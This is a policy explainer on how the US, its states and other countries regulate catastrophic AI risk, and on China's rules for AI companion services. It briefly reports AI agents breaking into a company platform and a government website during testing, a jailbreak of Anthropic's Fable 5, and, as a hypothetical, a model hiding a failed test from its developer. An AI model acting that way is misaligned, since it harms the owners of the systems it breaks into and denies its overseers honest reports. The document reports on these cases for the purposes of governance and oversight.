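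All three states may let providers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's rule, though the law firm Davis Polk (2026) found that no such federal rule existed when New York amended its act. California and New York would compare only the federal rule's reporting requirements and purpose with their own. Illinois will accept a federal rule only if it also requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's, so providers cannot use a federal rule to avoid being audited.

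## What does the United States federal government require?

As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires a provider to assess whether its models could cause a catastrophe. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers still had no clear consensus on what such a law should contain. Instead, the federal government has two voluntary arrangements from 2026: a government review of new models before release and an accord with six companies. It can also take a model off the market without a law on AI risk, as it did in June 2026 when it made Anthropic suspend its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

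### The voluntary review of new models

President Trump began by rescinding Biden's 2023 order on AI and then, on 23 January 2025, telling officials to end every measure the previous administration had taken to regulate advanced models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, partly reversed that course. Under its text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), federal agencies had 60 days to design a procedure with three parts:

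1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The decision depends on a classified benchmark of the model's cyber capabilities.
2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

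The 30 days are a maximum and end when the partners receive the model. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, describes a review before public release, but the public may receive the model later than the partners. Taft adds that an earlier version of the order allowed 90 days. The White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over concerns that the order would hurt American competitiveness, and the final version had the shorter period.

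Unlike the EU and the three states, the order selects models by what they can do, not by training compute, so it can cover small models that are dangerous for hacking. It would not cover a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was poor at finding software flaws. The threshold is classified, so a company cannot work out for itself whether its model exceeds it.

The order does not require developers to assess anything, and it states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval. The administration finished the framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but had not published it by the time of the network's later report, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not tell what the government would do if a test produced worrying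 results.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor the models' abilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should check it again. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

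The accord creates no regulatory requirements, though it covers more dangers than the June order and its layers resemble the management structure in the EU's code of practice. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that date too. If they meet these dates, they will have auditors a year before Illinois's audit requirement takes effect. The accord gives the government no way to penalize a company that misses a date.

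### How Washington suspended Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary reviews, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it could give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The two are the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public with safeguards, while Mythos 5 had some of them lifted and went to a limited group, as the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone, which its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the "net effect" of the directive.

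The concern was that a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, might help attackers. An Amazon researcher had found it, and Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic called the problem minor. It said the method was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do, as quoted by Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*. The company warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all releases of frontier models.

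On 26 June the department allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5. It later lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began to restore access worldwide, the Free Press Journal reported.

#### The legal basis

The letter relied on two provisions of export control law, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an export will end up serving military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, and it lets the department inform a particular company that it needs a licence.

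Both grounds are open to doubt. The regulation concerns certain countries, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented, though it acknowledges that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services.

It is also unclear whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt, since the user receives text, not the model's parameters or code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department's export bureau advised that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A bill now before Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau does not already have it.

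The department's best reply is that a foreign laboratory with access could distil the model into one of its own, which would in effect transfer some of the technology. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program does not count as an export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. The article argues that the possibility of laborious copying should not make access to an AI model an export either.

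No court settled the question. Legion, a legal technology company that used Fable 5, sued on 23 June but dropped its case after the government withdrew the directive, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026). The department could therefore try the same method again, but a company that challenged it would have a serious argument.

The method's main advantage was speed, since a procedure that took months would have been useless if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared. But no published standard specified what kind of assessment would have kept Anthropic's model available. The company said it had already spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, the British AI safety body and others. The administration had also banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, so using a secret letter against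 it invited suspicion of favouritism, whatever the department's real reasons.

The episode probably put pressure on other developers to cooperate with the voluntary review, because they had seen a competitor's product disappear overnight. On 26 June, another developer announced that it had shown its new models to the government and, at the government's request, would first release them only to a small group of partners.

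### The bills in Congress

Several bills would replace this improvised power with a defined one. They differ most in who could stop a model.

| Proposal | What the company must do about risk | Who checks | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Assess catastrophic risk and write a plan to manage it | Independent verification organisations | Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order |
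| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Keep the ability to shut the system down and report incidents | Department of Homeland Security | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks | Not settled | The government, subject to a challenge in court |
| Anthropic's draft | Test frontier models and disclose the findings | Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

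The FRONTIER Act is the closest to the state laws. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with others on 23 July 2026. According to the sponsors' summary in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), its requirements would vary with the developer's size and include risk plans, audits, incident reports and continuing assessments.

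The bill grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan had published in June. The draft used California's thresholds for casualties and property damage, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

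The largest addition to the state model is the emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The power would therefore cover models that a company is still training or uses only internally.

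The AI Kill Switch Act deals with shutdown more than assessment. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on the same day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would report covered incidents within 15 days, the department could then order them to slow down or shut down the system, and defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day.

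The act would apply only to systems trained with more than $100 million of computing power, which is close to the cost of reaching the states' compute threshold. An operator that offers the system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If courts applied the revenue test to each new model, the newest models would be exempt for months because they would have no earlier sales. The act would also exclude incidents during structured testing, although Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken into another company's platform during an internal test.

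Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a third approach, in which developers would have a legal duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could then go to federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays these terms from a September Reuters report. At that time, the senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts on testing. A duty of care would come closer to a limit on risk than anything in the state laws, because a company could breach it while following its own safety framework.

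Anthropic has offered Congress its own draft bill, which Politico revealed on 16 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to halt the model, but no other agency or official could suspend it. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, a shorter list than California's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

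Anthropic has an obvious interest in the court requirement after what happened in June. The requirement also has merit, because a judge would have to hear evidence and would have less reason than a cabinet secretary to favour or punish a particular company, though a secretary could act faster. The Senate draft compromises by letting the government act first and having a court review the decision afterwards.

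The word "imminent" could cause problems under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft. Suppose tests show that a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The company could argue that no catastrophe is imminent, because the work might take a year and nobody may have started. Yet if the company is about to publish the model's parameters, the government has to act before release, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

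Other proposals go much further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until Congress creates a federal agency to protect the public from AI risks.

### Should federal law override state law?

The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order of December 2025 told the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. The Justice Department later joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). That law concerns algorithmic discrimination, not catastrophic risk. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to the administration's campaign. In June 2026, Broadband Breakfast described the campaign as stalled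 in the courts.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Only Congress can fully preempt state laws, meaning override them with federal law, and it has so far refused. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill, and an attempt to preempt state rules through the annual defence bill also failed, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports. The White House asked Congress again in its 2026 legislative framework, which would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

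Supporters of preemption want to spare companies "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", as Representative Erin Houchin put it in a quote in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. For catastrophic risk, that patchwork is currently a modest burden. Only three states have such laws, and they are so similar that a large company can usually comply with all three by meeting the strictest requirements, such as the shortest deadline for incident reports. The burden would grow if ten states each required an audit by their own approved auditors. A practical argument for federal rules is also that agencies such as the NSA have classified knowledge and technical staff that a state emergency office lacks.

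The other side fears losing protections that Congress might never replace. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. The draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, but not how people use them. Trahan's office said that the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general would still enforce the new standards. Roll Call found no difference in the draft between federalizing those laws and preempting them.

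Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI proposed the useful test that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. On catastrophic risk alone, the June draft did fairly well. It required more frequent audits than Illinois does, but it normally allowed 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours in New York. A more lasting problem is that states could not go beyond the federal standard to respond to a new danger, and Congress has been slow to respond to the existing ones.

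The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November 2026 Trahan instead proposed a federal minimum standard, which would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not published bill text by late November.

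A federal floor would protect people in states with no AI safety law and let the other states experiment. It would do little for companies that want a single set of rules, since Illinois could keep its audits and New York could keep its deadline. Courts might also struggle to decide which law is more protective if, for example, a state required fewer audits than the federal government but gave its auditors wider access.

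In June, Anthropic wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". Its own draft federal law would override some state laws, including California's, which implies that the company considers the draft strong enough.

### What the November 2026 elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. The new majority improves the prospects for a federal floor because it will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get hearings. Lieu, who wants a federal floor, joins the House leadership. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, will enter the House.

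The president remains in office after the elections and still prefers voluntary measures. Senate Democrats will need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. If every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House to override a veto. Some Republicans support stricter rules, and both the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act have sponsors from each party.

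The outgoing Congress could still act before 3 January. Lieu wants a vote on his bill by then, and Obernolte said in September that he hoped to combine his proposals for a vote in December, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. But Senator John Kennedy, a Republican with a bill for a shutdown switch controlled by the companies, told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that broader AI legislation would probably be impossible in that period. Members will have to reintroduce any unfinished bills in the new Congress.

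The states may move faster. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November. Each new state safety law would raise the cost of complying with differing rules, and would add to the protections lost if a federal law barred stricter state rules.

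## What do other countries require?

South Korea, like the EU, requires providers of very powerful models to assess severe risks and report the results to the government. But in January 2026 its science ministry said that no model anywhere met the criteria for this duty, and it suspended most fines for at least a year. Britain, Japan, India and Singapore rely on voluntary testing or guidelines. Brazil has a bill, and Australia has a plan for legislation.

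### South Korea's safety duty

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, a year after it was enacted. It mainly promotes the AI industry, and the science ministry estimates that more than 80% of its provisions serve that purpose. It also regulates "high-impact" AI, which includes AI used in medicine, hiring and the supply of drinking water, according to CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation of the opening articles.

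Article 32 places a separate duty on providers of the most powerful AI, whatever its use, to address severe risk. They must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life cycle, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

The act leaves the scope of Article 32 to an enforcement decree, a set of detailed rules that the government can change without a new law. According to ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박* (2026), the duty applies only to AI that meets three tests at once:

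- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it uses the most advanced AI technology;
- it could have a widespread and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

The first test matches the American threshold. The third is much broader than California's definition of catastrophic risk, since it has no minimum number of deaths and covers fundamental rights, which include privacy and property under South Korea's constitution. But Article 32 applies only to models that meet all three tests. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is not covered even if it can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and the decree's tests include no exception like the one that lets the European Commission designate a smaller model.

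In August 2026, the conservative lawmaker Kim Sung-won and nine others proposed a bill that would partly close that gap by letting the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety, as 안 (2026) reports in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*. It was one of nine bills proposed in about six weeks to amend the act. Another would make companies decide in advance what an AI agent is allowed to do.

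### Does any model meet the three tests?

Two days before the act took effect, Kim Kyeong-man, who runs the ministry's AI policy office, told reporters that no AI in South Korea or abroad met the criteria. Kim called the duty a precaution against far more powerful AI in the future, according to ZDNet Korea. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung wrote that "superintelligence-level" AI trained with about 10^26 operations did not yet exist, according to another ZDNet Korea report.

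Ryu's statement is hard to reconcile with public estimates. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 is at more than four times the compute threshold. Kim's position is easier to defend, because a model above that threshold might still not meet the other two criteria. The ministry could argue that no model yet endangered enough people.

That argument has weakened. In April 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, responded to Anthropic's Mythos by writing that AI was changing the rules of cyber attack and defence, and promised closer monitoring of the country's critical infrastructure. His response makes it hard for the government to maintain that such a model poses no widespread danger. Mythos probably exceeds the compute threshold too, since Epoch AI's speculative estimate put Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4 above it.

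The ministry does not appear to have named any model as subject to the duty since January, so providers have to apply the tests themselves. Only the first test involves a number. Under the draft decree, the minister would publish further criteria, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*.

### What the draft notice would add

Article 32 also leaves the method of compliance to the ministry, which published a draft notice on it in the summer of 2026. The fullest English account of the notice is *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), a critical response from BSA, a software industry association whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

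Under the draft, a provider would have to report a safety incident in three stages. Suppose a company learns at noon on 1 March that its agent has malfunctioned and shut down hospital equipment, injuring patients. It would have to make a first report by noon on 2 March. If it reported right at that deadline, it would have to report on its initial response by 9 March and submit a final report by 17 March. The final report would have to explain the cause, the scale of the harm and how the company will prevent a repeat.

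BSA says these deadlines are out of step with comparable laws, and the first is shorter than the normal deadlines in the three US states and the EU code. The final deadline of 15 days is harder to justify, because finding out why a large model malfunctioned can take months and a company may just file its best guess. The EU code allows 60 days after the incident is over.

BSA also wants the reporting period to start only when the company has confirmed that a reportable incident took place. This would remove much of the uncertainty for companies, but it would also reward them for investigating slowly. New York's rule avoids that problem because the period starts once the company reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

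The draft defines an incident as a realised risk, or serious harm to public safety, "due to a malfunction of an AI or a similar cause". BSA fears that this could include trivial errors, and that companies might then assess fewer risks so they have fewer incidents to report. The definition could also be too narrow, because a model that writes malware exactly as criminals ask has not obviously malfunctioned.

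Another dispute concerns companies that modify someone else's model. The draft would apply all of Article 32 to any company whose "substantial modification" brings an AI within the three tests, but it doesn't define the term. If a model was trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and a second company added 1.5 × 10^25 through further training, the total would be 1.05 × 10^26. If the ministry considered that change substantial and the model met the other tests, the second company would have to assess risks from the whole training process, despite doing only 14% of it and perhaps never having seen the original data. The first company would have no duties under Article 32. Under the EU's one-third test, the second company would normally have to add more than 3 × 10^25 operations before it became the model's provider.

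BSA proposes limiting the second company's duties to the risks its own changes create. That is fair to the company, but by itself it would leave nobody responsible for dangers already in the original model.

These requirements may change, because in March 2026 the ministry set up a working group of companies, academics and civil society organisations to review the act. BSA, which takes part, expects the group to consider whether training compute is still a suitable criterion and whether the duty should apply to models or to the finished systems built on them. BSA has asked the ministry to delay the notice until the group has considered these questions.

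### Fines and the grace period

Companies had asked the ministry to suspend the duties. It refused but agreed to enforce them flexibly, as Yoo (2025) reports in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. For at least a year from 22 January 2026, the ministry will investigate and fine companies only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of human rights. Officials say they may extend this period, depending on market conditions and international standards.

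South Korea's fines will remain small afterwards. The maximum is 30 million won (about $20,300), and the ministry can fine only a company that has ignored an order to correct the problem, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. California's maximum is about 50 times as high. For a company that spends more than $100 million training models, the order and the publicity around it will matter more than the fine.

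South Korea's AI act requires a foreign company without an office in the country to appoint a local representative if it has worldwide revenue above 1 trillion won (about $680 million), Korean sales above 10 billion won or a million daily users in the country. OpenAI and Google met these criteria when the act took effect, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026).

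Before South Korea's AI act took effect, the think tank ITIF objected that the law burdens companies with paperwork instead of judging how their systems perform. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) also calls the compute threshold blunt. The paperwork criticism will be fair if the ministry only collects the reports it receives. But the act provides for an AI Safety Institute that could check them, and *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* (정, 2026) describes the institute as building a national system for evaluating AI.

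Funding may limit what the institute can do. The ministry plans to spend less than 30 billion won (about $20 million) on AI safety and trust in 2027, against more than 6 trillion won on performance and infrastructure, according to figures that a lawmaker obtained and 박 (2026) reports in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. The safety budget is less than a fifth of the cost of training a single model to the act's compute threshold.

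### Countries that rely on cooperation

Britain has no law that makes providers assess frontier models or submit them for testing. It relies on the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models with the developers' consent.

In April 2026, for example, the institute tested Mythos Preview. The model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, ZDNet Korea reported. The institute published the results and urged organisations to install security updates, control access and keep thorough logs. A provider that cooperates with Britain may therefore have its model's dangerous abilities made public, but it does not need the institute's approval to release the model.

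Japan's AI promotion law of 2025 has no penalties, so a provider that doesn't assess catastrophic risks may be criticized but not fined. Two Japanese ministries set out more specific expectations in guidelines updated in March 2026. The section for businesses involved with advanced AI systems draws on the Hiroshima Process, principles that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. Under the G7's accompanying code of conduct, developers should look for risks including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves.

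India and Singapore also use guidelines. India's, from November 2025, list loss of control as a risk of AI. Singapore's framework for AI agents, from January 2026, recommends limiting what an agent can do and having a person approve important actions. The guidelines affect providers mostly through customers, who may ask for evidence that a provider follows them before they buy.

### Brazil and Australia

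Brazil's Senate approved an AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. Providers don't have to submit anything under the bill unless it becomes law. The Senate's text would require developers of general-purpose AI classed as posing systemic risk to document their tests and the remaining risks before release. Fines could reach 50 million reais per violation, far above South Korea's maximum.

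Australia plans to require independent evaluation and incident reports from frontier AI companies that want to do business there, and to create a regulator for them, according to ZDNet Korea. The government decided to legislate after an OpenAI agent broke into a government website. It learned of the breach from OpenAI in September 2026, concluded that the company had not disclosed enough, and announced its plan in November. It has not yet decided which models the law will cover or when it will start. Providers have no new duties for now, but those that sell to Australian customers have good reason to look for an outside evaluator.

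### Why test models instead of regulating them?

A government with its own testers does not have to rely on what a company says about its model. It can also change its tests within days when a new danger appears, while a legislature may need years to change a law. South Korea passed its AI act in December 2024 and was still drafting the rules for Article 32 twenty months later.

Countries that are trying to build an AI industry have another reason to favor testing. *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”* (박, 2026) reports Bae's argument in September 2026 that a leading country has room to slow down but one that is catching up does not, and should accelerate while making sure its brakes work. Testing seems to be a safeguard that puts little burden on local companies. Choi Ki-young, head of Anthropic's Korean business, similarly told a conference in October that if an outside or government-backed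 body could check models quickly enough, companies could also release them quickly, according to Newspim. Anthropic would benefit from such a system, but the point holds for any provider whose releases depend on a check.

The main objection to testing by invitation is that a government can lose its access. The company may change its mind, or its government may intervene, as Washington did when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. President Lee Jae-myung reached this conclusion in July and told officials to plan as if South Korea would be cut off from Mythos, 서 (2026) reports in *李대통령 "미토스 접근 막힌다고 보고 대비해야"*. He compared the situation to having someone else guard your front gate, who might one day open it in a bad mood and walk away. In October, Bae confirmed to parliament that the country had no access to the model, according to 이 (2026) in *종일 프런티어AI 공방*.

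South Korea plans to respond by developing its own frontier model with about 5 trillion won of public money. Lawmakers questioned the plan in October. The model could help defend Korean networks, but officials would not learn from it what a foreign model can do.

A legal duty to provide access would help more, but only with companies that want to sell in the country. The EU can make access a condition of entering its market, which few providers would give up. A smaller country has less leverage, and no country can force a company to hand over a model that the company's own government forbids it to export. Legal duties are also of limited use when criminals abroad use a model to attack a country where the model's provider does no business.

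Voluntary testing has a second weakness, even when access is secure. If Britain's institute found that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, it could warn the provider and the public, but it would need the provider's agreement or some other legal power to keep the model off the market. South Korea's act imposes only tiny fines, but it lets the ministry order a company to correct a breach. Australia's plan to combine independent evaluation with a regulator would go further than either if parliament lets the regulator act on the evaluators' findings.

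## What must providers of human-like AI services assess?

Since 15 July 2026, China has required companies that offer AI companions to assess the safety of their services and send the results to a provincial regulator. The EU, California and New York also have rules on chatbots that seem human, but these consist mainly of notices, safeguards and bans.

All of these rules concern services that a company has designed to seem human. A companion app that tells a user it missed them is doing what its provider built it to do, and the provider can change the design. A model that deceives people on its own, for example by concealing a failed test from its developer, is a separate problem because nobody designed that behaviour and the developer may not notice it. China's 2024 clause on AI that deceives humans was about such models.

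### Which services China covers

Five government bodies led by the CAC, China's internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures on human-like interaction services on 10 April 2026. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) is a complete Japanese translation by the law firm シティユーワ法律事務所. The measures cover services for the public in China that simulate a natural person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication, and that provide sustained emotional interaction, such as care, companionship or support.

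The measures exclude customer service, factual question answering, work assistants, study aids and research tools, unless they involve sustained emotional interaction. A maths tutor is therefore exempt, but it may lose the exemption if it remembers a pupil's quarrels with friends and comforts the pupil every evening. Lawyers writing on Mondaq make the same point about a work assistant that tracks an employee's moods across conversations.

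The measures do not specify how long or how emotional an interaction must be. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes a test proposed by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps to draft Chinese standards. A conversation would count as emotional if it met two of three criteria: the system actively recognises the user's emotions, its answers depend on what it recognises, and it has a "structured empathetic style". Many general chatbots might meet that test whenever a user is upset. TC260 has called for submissions for a standard to accompany the measures, and that standard could settle the question.

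### The safety assessment

A provider must assess its service and send the report to the provincial internet regulator when:

- it launches a human-like service or adds such features to an existing one;
- new technology significantly changes the service;
- the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users;
- the service poses a risk to national security or the public interest;
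- regulators ask for an assessment.

An app needs an assessment if it meets either of the two user thresholds. An app with 1.2 million accounts needs one even if only 60,000 people use it each month, and so does an app with 150,000 accounts if 100,000 of them are active.

The assessment must focus on:

- the provider's safety measures;
- its handling of training data;
- how it recognises users in extreme distress and what it then does;
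- the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service;
- protections for minors and older people;
- the handling of complaints;
- the correction of serious safety problems that the provider or a regulator has already found.

At launch, a provider has no user numbers or complaints to report, so the first assessment has to rely largely on plans and tests. The assessment at the user thresholds is more informative because it can draw on how people actually behave.

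Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) interprets the launch requirement as a duty to submit the report before the service opens. That interpretation fits the rule that app stores must check the assessment and can refuse to list an app without one. But the measures do not require the regulator to approve the report. Provincial officials conduct a desk review of the reports every year, and can inspect a provider or order it to redo an assessment it did not do properly.

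According to legal analysis on Mondaq, this assessment is separate from the filing for generative AI services and from algorithm registration. A company that builds an AI companion on its own model may therefore have to complete all three.

### The missing measure of dependence

Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) says the measures are meant to curb emotional dependence. Yet the assessment has no separate item for it, as Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out. The nearest item is how long people use the service, which is a poor measure of dependence. A widower who talks to an AI companion for three hours a day might otherwise have watched television alone. A teenager might use one for 40 minutes a day but stop confiding in anyone else.

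The measures prohibit providers from flattering users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer, and from making dependence a goal of the service. But they don't set an acceptable level of dependence or a method for measuring it. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law told 冯 (*拟人化互动服务之变*, 2026) that companies have no quantitative standard for deciding when an AI induces addiction or when a user's emotions call for human intervention. By contrast, the national standard for ordinary chatbots sets pass rates for its tests.

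*人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) proposes adding an advance risk test. It also proposes that regulators consider users' mental state when deciding who needs special protection, because the measures use too simple a standard. A depressed 30-year-old, for instance, gets none of the extra protection that minors and older people receive.

### What providers must do for users

The required safeguards are much more specific than the assessment. A provider must collect each user's age and other necessary details, such as a guardian or emergency contact, and tell users that they are dealing with AI. After every two hours of continuous use, it must remind them how long they have been using the service. The measures apply this reminder to everyone, although Latham & Watkins' summary lists it under users who show signs of dependence. For those users, the provider must also display a pop-up or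 similar notice that the content comes from an AI.

When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly. This rule addresses a known sales technique in which some chatbots respond to a goodbye by making the user feel guilty, as Xin Yanyan of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance explains in *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Legal Affairs Reference, 2026).

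If a user shows extreme emotions, the service must produce calming messages and encourage the user to seek help. If the user clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm, or faces a major financial loss, the provider must also help the user and contact their guardian or emergency contact. Contacting that person could harm the user if the contact is a violent husband or the parent a teenager is afraid of, and the measures include no exception for such cases.

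Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18. They need a parent's or guardian's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14. They must identify minors and switch them to a special mode with time limits. In this mode, guardians can receive risk alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending.

The rules for older users are lighter. Providers must guide them towards healthy use, display risks prominently and respond to their questions and requests for help.

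### What changed from the draft

Most of the differences from the draft that 国家互联网信息办公室 (2025), the CAC under its Chinese name, published on 27 December 2025 make compliance easier:

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final measures, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction | Sustained emotional interaction, with listed exclusions |
| Dependence | Provider must assess users' emotions and degree of dependence | No explicit duty to assess them |
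| Suicidal users | A human takes over the conversation | Provider gives assistance |
| Minors | Emotional companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; consent for other services under 14 |
| Older users | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance and risk warnings |
| Training on users' conversations | Separate consent for all such data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |
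| Fines | None specified | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

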